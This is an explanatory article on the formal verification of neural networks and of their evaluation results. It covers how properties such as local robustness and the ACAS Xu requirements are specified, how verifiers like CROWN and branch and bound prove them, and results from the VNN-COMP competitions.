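# Formal verification of machine-learning systems and of their evaluation results: what can be proven and what cannot

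## What it means to prove something about a machine-learning system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. Engineers first developed it for hardware circuits and software, where a designer normally has a description of what the circuit or program should do and wants to know whether the finished product matches it. The Stony Brook AI Institute's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021) describes the general method as running an algorithm on a model of the system and a formal property to produce either a proof or an example of an error. Since 2020, researchers have held a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks.

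Learned systems fit the scheme badly because nobody wrote down what the network should compute. The developers of a traffic-sign recogniser collect labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, a 2025 paper on verifying network code, notes that this process gives no formal guarantee about the resulting behaviour. Some networks do come with something like a specification. The 45 small networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, replaced a lookup table of several gigabytes, and their designers could state requirements in aviation terms, such as that the system must command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen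 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu statements, proving 139 and refuting 47. No one has a comparable list for road signs, because no one can define a stop sign in terms of pixel values.

### The network as a function

Once training ends, the numbers inside a network (its parameters, or weights) stop changing, and what remains is a function f. An image x goes in, a fixed series of arithmetic steps follows, and f(x) comes out. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, writes the standard case layer by layer:

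x₀ = x,  xₗ = σ(Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ),  f(x) = x_L

Here Wₗ and bₗ hold the weights of layer l, L is the number of layers, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, f(x) is a list of scores, one per class, and the answer is the class with the highest score.

The running example from here on is an imaginary traffic-sign classifier with close real counterparts. In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) trained compact networks on a public collection of German road-sign photographs in 43 classes. Their most accurate network on German signs has about 1.8 million parameters and takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers). It labels 96.45% of the German test images correctly. Anyone who has the network file can compute f(x) for any image x, but there are too many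 possible images to check them all this way.

A property is a precise mathematical statement about f. In the form that Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use, a precondition φ picks out a set of inputs and a postcondition ψ picks out the acceptable outputs. The property holds if f(φ) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every input in the first set has its output in the second. Local robustness is the most common example. For a given image x* and a distance ε, it requires that

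for every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε, the classifier gives x the same class as x*

where ‖x − x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value.

Testing such a property means trying some of the images. Suppose each of the 12,288 colour values can stay the same or change by one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That allows 3 to the power 12,288 different images, a number with 5,863 digits, so even a billion tests would leave almost all of them unchecked. A proof covers the whole set at once, for example by calculating limits on each class's score that hold for every image in the set. If the lower limit for "stop" is above the upper limit for every other class, no image in the set can change the answer. Testing still has the advantage that a single image that changes the answer is enough to refute the property.

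### Verifiers, certificates and the trusted base

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. It may also return "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it accepts.

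Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the opposite case, a program that is complete but not sound. It defines a verifier as complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. A program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" when it finds none is complete by this definition, but its result is not a proof, because the search may have missed a counterexample. Soundness matters more to someone who has to rely on the result, because an unsound verifier can give a false guarantee, while an incomplete one wastes some effort and leaves some true properties unproven. Singh and colleagues describe the leading verifiers as incomplete in general.

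Verifiers can also have bugs, like any other software. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. Anyone can easily check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. An answer of "proved" comes with no such evidence unless the verifier also produces a *certificate*, data that lets a simpler program check the answer.

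Many steps in verification require showing that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. For example, no x satisfies both x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ −3, because multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The multipliers (1, 1) are the certificate. With thousands of inequalities, finding suitable multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states that the computation needed for the check is linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers involved. The competition does not yet require certificates for "proved" answers, but Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

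*Proof assistants* such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle extend machine checking to mathematics in general. People write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. A deliberately small component called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each proof. According to the Rocq Prover manual, users build proofs with helper programs called tactics, which may be large and complicated, but the tactics only assemble a proof object that the kernel then verifies. A mistake in a tactic therefore cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel works.

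That condition belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything unproved that must be correct for a proof to mean what its readers think it means. The trusted base includes the kernel, and kernels do fail occasionally. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a fix, released on 28 July 2026, for a bug that allowed a malicious program to get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. The wording of the theorem is in the trusted base too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean", and only a human reader can answer the second. For networks, the trusted base also includes the match between the file that was analysed and the program that runs. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean*, a framework for defining and verifying networks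 inside Lean, that export tools, number formats and preprocessing can all make the two differ, so that a correct proof applies to a different network from the one in use.

### An evaluation as a computation

Most of what the public hears about a model comes from evaluations, and an evaluation is itself a computation. Inspect, the evaluation framework of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds each one from a dataset of samples with target answers, a solver that produces an answer to each sample, and a scorer. For the purposes of proof it helps to separate four ingredients: the model f, the inputs with their reference answers (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), a grader g that marks each output, and a scoring rule s that combines the marks. The reported result is then

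s( g(f(x₁), y₁), …, g(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

For the traffic-sign classifier, g gives 1 when the predicted class matches the label and 0 otherwise, and s adds up these values. Once all four ingredients are fixed, they determine the score, so "the score is 9,612" becomes a mathematical statement that a proof can establish or a recalculation can refute.

Readers can also use the formula to check whether a published score is fully defined. A scoring rule that counts stop signs double would give the same classifier a different score, and both scores would be correct. If a language model picks its words partly at random, the inputs must include the random numbers. If a second model does the grading, its weights are part of g. If any of these details is left unspecified, the score could refer to more than one computation, and a proof has to be about a single one.

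### Four claims about one classifier

Suppose a developer runs the classifier on a file of 10,000 labelled images and gets 9,612 right. Four quite different claims might follow in the press release:

- (a) This model scored 9,612 out of 10,000 on this file.
- (b) No change of up to a stated size to this image alters the answer.
- (c) The error rate on images drawn like the test images is below a stated bound.
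- (d) The car will obey the signs on the road.

Claims (a), (b) and (c) can be theorems. Claim (d) can be one only relative to a mathematical description of the road.

**Claim (a)** concerns a finite calculation, and its premises only specify which one: the weights, the file, the grader and scoring rule, and the arithmetic. The arithmetic must be specified because computers round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. For the same sort of reason, an image whose top two scores nearly tie can change class from one machine to another, which would change the result from 9,612 to 9,611.

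The simplest way to establish (a) is to rerun the evaluation. Someone without access to the weights would need an attestation, which is evidence from cryptography or secure hardware that the developer carried out the stated computation. Lean can also handle a heavy calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result, but this requires trusting the compiler as well. None of these methods checks whether the labels are correct, and (a) would still be true if 200 of them were wrong.

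**Claim (b)** covers an enormous number of images, nearly all of which no camera has taken, but it requires no assumption about the world. It depends on the weights, the image, the size of the change, how the change is measured, and again the arithmetic, because a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds.

A good score under (a) does not imply (b). The 2026 competition included 45 statements of this kind about three of Postovan and Erașcu's networks, which label between 81% and 96% of German test images correctly. The statements covered three images per network and five sizes of change, with up to eight minutes of computing per statement. No tool proved any of them, and the most successful tool found counterexamples to 36. Nine images are too few to estimate how fragile these networks are across the whole test set. The absence of proofs may partly reflect the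 tools' limits, since only three of the thirteen settled any of the statements, but the counterexamples are still real failures of the networks.

(b) does not guarantee a good score either. Singh and colleagues mention a classifier that assigns every input to the same class, which makes it perfectly robust but nearly useless. Local robustness guarantees that the answer stays the same near x*, so a wrong answer at x* stays wrong nearby.

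**Claim (c)** is the first that requires an assumption about where the images come from. It assumes that the test images and future images are drawn independently from the same source, and that nobody used the test images to build the model. Under these assumptions, probability theory turns the count in (a) into a bound on the true error rate. The bound holds at a stated confidence level, which allows for the chance that the test images were unusually easy. Because the error rate is an average, the bound does not guarantee a correct result for any particular sign.

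Researchers have checked theorems of this family with proof assistants, as in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025). Verification tools can also supply part of the argument. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses them to bound how strongly a trained model depends on its particular training data, then applies a probability inequality to extend the result from that sample to the distribution it was drawn from.

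A certificate with "generalization" in its name may prove less than (c). In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), the developer proves the value of a metric calculated from the final model and its training data. A low value counts as evidence that the model will do well on new data, but the paper states that the proof does not cover the link between the metric and the true gap in performance. The theorem is therefore of kind (a), about the result of a calculation, and the step to (c) rests on experiment.

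The premise about the source of the images matters. Postovan and Erașcu's best network scored 96.45% on German signs but only 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though the comparison kept only the classes that each collection shared with the German one. A bound derived from the German images would remain a correct theorem, but it wouldn't apply to images of Belgian signs.

**Claim (d)** depends on much more than f. The car operates in a loop, which Manino describes for control systems in general. Sensors turn the state of the physical system into numbers, a controller computes a command, actuators carry it out, and the physical state changes in response. To prove that the car stops at every stop sign, one needs equations for its motion and brakes, a model of which images the camera can produce from which scenes, limits on what other road users may do, and a definition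 of "obey" that covers the case where a police officer waves the car through.

Together these make up a world model, and the theorem takes the form "in every situation this model allows, the car obeys the signs". Mathematics can prove that conditional statement, but checking whether the actual road stays within the model takes measurement and observation. If the model contains no stop signs with stickers on them, the theorem does not cover such signs, even if the proof is correct.

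## Writing down the property to be proved

Most requirements for a trained model begin as an ordinary sentence, such as "a small change to the picture should not change the answer". Someone then has to turn the sentence into a precondition P and a postcondition Q. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general form as

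for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A verifier can check a foolish P and Q as readily as sensible ones, so the usefulness of its result depends heavily on the person who writes them.

The sentence about the picture is a wish for local robustness. For a photograph x* of a stop sign, let c be the class "stop" and f_j(x) the score for class j. Written out in single colour values and scores, the property is

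for every x: ( |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ) ⇒ ( f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ c )

Verifiers usually negate the property and search for an x within the limits for which some other class scores at least as high as "stop".

Even this short formula requires deciding what c means and how to measure change. If c is the correct label, rather than the label the network assigns to x*, the property is false whenever the network misclassifies the original photograph. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible to a person, but the formula does not cover it because the shift can change many colour values by far more than ε.

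### The ACAS Xu properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states ten properties for the aircraft-advisory networks of ACAS Xu. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

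| | Requirement | Networks tested in 2017 | Result in 2017 | Hours of computing, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
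| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
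| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

In symbols, with d for distance in feet, θ and h for the intruder's direction and heading in radians, and v and w for the two speeds in feet per second, property 3 is:

for every input with 1500 ≤ d ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, h ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960,
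min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict

In the formal property, "directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and "approaching" means that the intruder's heading is within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite of one's own.

A refutation can mean that either the network or the property is wrong. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed that the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it replaced, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Since the yearly competition still uses the same ten properties, these 35 cases probably make up most of its 47 ACAS Xu refutations.

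Checking Property 6 on a single network took just over two days in 2017. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per statement so that the whole set would fit into six hours, and that three tools settled every statement within that limit. These tools had better algorithms and, unlike the 2017 prototype, used graphics processors.

### Comparing two inputs, or generating them

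Some requirements concern pairs of inputs. A database may use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. This is monotonicity:

for every x and x′: x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A common fairness property has a similar form. If two loan applications x and x′ differ only in the applicant's sex, f must give the same decision for both. This property rules out only direct use of that entry. A network that never receives the applicant's sex meets it automatically, even if it makes much the same distinctions from occupation or shopping habits.

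A verifier can check a statement about pairs of inputs by placing two copies of the network side by side. Katz and colleagues did this for global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other have outputs within ε of each other. The second copy doubles the number of ReLU units, and the inputs range over the whole input space instead of a small region around one point. Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks.

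Other properties replace the independent pixel changes of local robustness with changes that look more realistic. For one competition benchmark, the designers trained a generative network G that takes a handwritten digit x* and a few control values z and produces a slanted version of the digit. The property requires the classifier to label G(x*, z) correctly for every z in a small ball. The best tools proved 64 of the benchmark's 72 statements and refuted the other eight. These proofs cover only images that G can produce, and someone has to look at the images to judge whether they resemble real slanted handwriting.

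A property can be described more physically in terms of camera movement. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see as it moves forward or turns slightly. For each pixel, the designers recorded the lowest and highest value during the movement, and the property covers every image within those limits. That includes images that no camera position would produce, because each pixel can vary independently. The best tools proved 93 of 100 statements and refuted six, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

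### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

The competition uses VNN-LIB, a text format for writing properties, alongside network files in the widely used ONNX format. Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects. It could describe only one network with one input and one output, and it could not specify whether numbers were exact reals or rounded as in computer arithmetic.

Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the networks. One group wanted to compare the output of an aircraft-taxiing network with a linear function of its input, which could not be written in version 1.0, so they added a connection that copied the input into the output. The designers of a power-grid benchmark built the sines and cosines of their physical constraints into the network for a similar reason. Such changes move part of the property into the network file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*,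 Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to the related practice of merging several networks into one, because the file the verifier analyses then differs from the deployed files.

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of version 2.0, announced its release on the *vnn-list* mailing list on 14 December 2025. A query now declares each network with the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs, and can refer to several networks or to values inside a network. The following query, without its version line, concerns a network with two inputs whose output should never fall when the first input rises:

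```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample in which the first input is at least as large in the second copy, the other input is equal, and the output is lower. A result of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. "equal-to f" marks both declarations as the same network, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other.

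The label "float32" specifies 32-bit rounded arithmetic, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. To avoid excluding these tools, Roy and colleagues let an author write "real" instead of "float32", which permits the simpler analysis and records that rounding could invalidate the result. They also defined the meaning of every query mathematically and checked the definitions for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Version 2.0 was adopted quickly, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a specification in it, though tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not support a construct.

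VNN-LIB still describes properties in terms of the network's own inputs, which may be very different from the quantities an engineer works with. The ACAS Xu networks take rescaled numbers, so a distance of 1,500 feet appears in a query as roughly −0.30. In Vehicle, a specification language that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues presented in 2025, an engineer writes the property in feet and radians, along with the rescaling rule, and a compiler translates it into queries for a verifier. The compiler can also turn the same specification into a training penalty that pushes the network towards satisfying the property, and into a statement for a proof assistant. Readers can then check the rescaling rule instead of trusting converted decimals, but they also have to trust the compiler.

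### Why nobody can write "classify every pedestrian correctly"

A better language does not help when nobody knows what to write in it. In the general form, the wish reads

for every x: Pedestrian(x) ⇒ f(x) = "pedestrian"

The conclusion is easy to state, but the assumption has to specify which images show a pedestrian using only colour values. It must include a child half hidden by a parked car and exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Anyone who could write that formula could use it as the classifier and would not need the network. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that verifying a car's perception in the classic sense would require a formal definition of every type of road user, which they consider extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write.

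Local robustness avoids the problem by using a human's label for one image and assuming that it also fits the neighbouring images. This is reasonable when ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, is small. At ε = 128, on the scale from 0 to 255, a uniform mid-grey image is within reach of every photograph, so no classifier can be both correct and robust on a stop sign and a speed-limit sign. Generative properties instead replace "images of a pedestrian" with "images that this generator produces". Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour of the whole system, such as the distance a car keeps from obstacles, which requires a model of the world around the car.

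### A box around a sentence

Text adds a further difficulty because sentences do not start out as numbers. The safeNLP benchmark contains two small classifiers that could screen questions to a chatbot. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", since EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other recognises medical queries, which a chatbot may have to avoid answering.

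For each sentence that a classifier should recognise, the designers produced variants with typing errors, changed words and, using the language model Vicuna, new phrasings. The existing network Sentence-BERT turned the variants into vectors, which the benchmark represents as points with 30 coordinates. The lowest and highest values of each coordinate define the smallest box around the points. The property is that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the "positive" class, the one it should recognise. The best tools proved 418 of 1,080 such statements and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside boxes of this kind.

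The box contains the variants used to build it, but those don't need a proof because the classifier can simply be run on each one. The proof adds something only if the box also contains other sentences with the same meaning, and most of the box contains no sentences at all. It has 2³⁰ corners, over a billion, each combining extreme values that may never occur together in a real sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

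They measured the consequences by generating new variants of the sentences and checking whether these fell inside the verified regions. Small regions of a fixed size around single sentences were easy to verify but contained few new variants. Larger ones contained more but were harder to verify. Boxes built from variants did better on both measures, partly because their size suited the data and partly because their shape fitted it more closely. The improvement depends on the method that generates the variants, and users may phrase their questions in ways that the method never produces.

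A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased sentence leaves out the question of whether the other party is human. If its point lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting how often this happens alongside the share of regions proved. They also filter the variants beforehand, using human judges and automatic measures of similarity.

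The counterexamples are hard to interpret for the same reason. An engineer can look at a counterexample image and decide whether it matters, but there is no general way to turn a point in the box back into a sentence. The 662 refutations therefore cannot be counted as 662 questions that the classifiers would get wrong, and some may correspond to no possible question.

### Faults to look for

If no input satisfies the assumptions, the formula is true of every network, including an untrained one. A small typo can cause this. For example, Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires a heading of at least 3.10 radians, and the largest possible heading is π, about 3.1416. If the bound had been mistyped as 3.15, no input would have satisfied the assumptions and all 45 networks would have passed. A simple safeguard is to find one input that satisfies the assumptions and inspect it before starting the proof.

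A region can also contain inputs but be too small to matter. Ordinary digital images store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If ε is less than one step on that scale, the only storable image in the region is the original, and the proof establishes no more about such images than a single test would. Property 3 is also narrow. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet apart, so the property covers only encounters in which they are less than a second from meeting. Even the strongest available turn, three degrees per second, would have very little time to take effect.

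Finally, a useless model may satisfy the property. All 1,080 safeNLP statements require the answer "positive", so a classifier that gave this answer to every input would pass them all, even though a chatbot using it would say that it is a machine in reply to unrelated questions. Similarly, a collision-avoidance network that always advised "strong right" would satisfy ACAS Xu properties 3, 4 and 5. It would fail 6 and 10, which require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, and 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Specification writers can check for this problem by testing a model that always gives the same answer. If that model passes, the specification needs another property that the model would fail.

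## Proving a property of a fixed neural network

The leading verifiers combine three steps to prove or disprove a written property of a trained network. They calculate rough limits on the output, tighten those limits by replacing each ReLU with straight lines, and divide the problem into cases wherever the limits are still too loose. All three steps can be done by hand for a network with two ReLU units.

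### A two-unit example

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each take any value between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y is at most 3 and, if possible, that y is at most 2.5.

The roughest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct, but it proves neither statement. The output y cannot reach 4, because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic does not rule out 4 because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs.

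Straight lines keep that record. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range. Using the line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the first statement is proved. The second remains open, since a limit of 3 allows values above 2.5.

To go further, the engineer can consider separately whether each unit is active (its input is positive, so it passes it on unchanged) or inactive (it outputs zero). Within each case the network is linear:

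- both active: y = 2x₁, at most 2
- only h₁ active: y = x₁ + x₂, at most 2
- only h₂ active: y = x₁ − x₂, at most 2
- neither active: y = 0

The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2, so 2 is the exact maximum. That input is also a counterexample to any smaller upper bound, such as "y is at most 1.9".

| Method | Upper limit on y | "y at most 3" | "y at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | unknown | unknown |
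| A line above each ReLU | 3 | proved | unknown |
| Splitting into cases | 2 | proved | proved |

Three cases are enough to prove the second statement. If h₁ is inactive, the line above h₂ already gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, whether or not h₂ is active. Only the case where h₁ is active needs a second split. Skipping one case hardly matters here, but an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. A proof is possible only if the verifier can eliminate these combinations in very large groups.

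### Bounds for larger networks

Interval bound propagation (IBP) extends interval arithmetic to a whole network. Suppose each input to a layer lies within r of a central value c, where r and c are lists with one entry per input. The layer's values Wx + b then lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero, and the result goes into the next layer. This takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice. But in a deep network, each layer adds its own overestimate to the previous layer's, so the final intervals are often too wide to prove the property.

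CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the second step. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)  for any α from 0 to 1

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is the line z/2 + 1. A unit whose range lies on one side of zero needs no approximation, because its output is either z or 0 throughout that range. CROWN starts from the quantity of interest, such as the score for "stop" minus the score for "speed limit", and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. The minimum of the resulting linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. If it is positive, "stop" scores higher than "speed limit" everywhere in the box.

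The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives the exact lower limit, y ≥ 0. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically, much as training adjusts weights, to make the final limit as tight as possible. Stopping the adjustment early may leave the limit looser, but it will still be true.

Several other verifiers pass geometric shapes through the network instead of lines. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes that record how values depend on the same inputs. On the two-unit network, a standard zonotope calculation gives an upper limit of 3, the same limit that the lines gave.

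### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns the third step into a general procedure. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the region in two, computes a bound for each part, drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. For a ReLU network this procedure must end, because after enough splits every unit is fixed as active or inactive and the network is linear. It may take a very long time, though, since the general problem is NP-complete.

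A verifier can split on a unit or on an input. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5 gives three strips, and recalculating the lines in each limits y to at most 4/3, 1.8 and 2.4. These limits also prove "y is at most 2.5". Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in aircraft control, but an image has thousands of inputs. PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small networks and ReLU units for larger ones.

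Splitting on a unit adds a constraint that bound propagation should use. When both units in the example are active, y = 2x₁, which could be as low as −2 over the whole square. But this case also assumes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and adding the two gives 2x₁ ≥ 0, so y is at least 0. β-CROWN searches for the multipliers to apply to such constraints before adding them (here 1 and 1) while it propagates the bounds, without having to call a separate solver for every case. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

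Verifiers also look for counterexamples, usually before they attempt a proof, because finding one makes the harder steps unnecessary. The most common method, projected gradient descent, starts from an input in the region and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that brings the network closest to breaking the property. If a step leaves the region, the method moves the input back to the nearest point inside it.

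### Exact solvers

An older approach hands the network to a general-purpose solver. Mixed integer programming describes each ReLU with linear inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a unit in the example,

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 2a,  h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If the solver temporarily allows fractional values of a, adding the last two inequalities gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the familiar line. The solver then branches on the value of a, much as a neural network verifier branches on units.

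Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first enforces only the linear constraints. When searching for an input with y ≥ 2.5, it might try x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.25. The values of h₁ and h₂ add up to 2.5, but both units should output 1 for this input. Reluplex then corrects individual variables, and splits on a unit only when repeated corrections have failed to make its input and output consistent with the ReLU function. Marabou, its 2019 successor, adds stronger bound calculations and can divide a query among several processors.

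NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bound calculations with a technique from logic solvers called clause learning. For example, once it has shown that y cannot exceed 2.5 while h₁ is inactive, it can record that any counterexample must have h₁ active. In a large network, such records prevent the solver from repeatedly searching cases it has already ruled out.

### The limit on treating units separately

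CROWN and related methods approximate each ReLU separately. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) computed the best bounds that methods of this kind can achieve. They found that these bounds closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so better optimisation alone was unlikely to help much.

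The two-unit network shows this barrier. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both units receive an input of 1, and the line above each ReLU allows an output of up to 1.5. Neither unit's description rules out 1.5, so no choice of lines for separate units can bring the limit on y below 3.

A constraint on both units together can. In all four cases from the example,

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

This excludes the impossible pair of outputs and gives the exact maximum of 2 without any splitting. Constraints that remove impossible points are called cutting planes. Two extensions of CROWN use them. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new ones from the results of branch and bound. Splitting also gets past the barrier, because it replaces the approximation with the exact function one unit at a time. The most successful verifiers now use both cutting planes and splitting.

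### What the tools can prove

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest among seven tools on equally priced cloud machines. Teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. The time limits for all the statements in a benchmark could total at most six hours. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for a missing answer, and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, regardless of the number of statements.

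A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half the entrants voted for it, and 16 qualified. The networks ranged from artificial test cases with about a hundred parameters to an image generator with 68 million. Others classified images, sentences or malware, controlled aircraft, or estimated the remaining life of machine parts. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won with 2,575 statements solved, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The organisers concluded that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

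α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 statements. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The increase over 2025 is no measure of progress, because the set of statements was larger.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 statements, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It used mostly familiar methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes and integer programming. The result suggests building a competitive verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming, although the team included a researcher who had been developing such tools for years.

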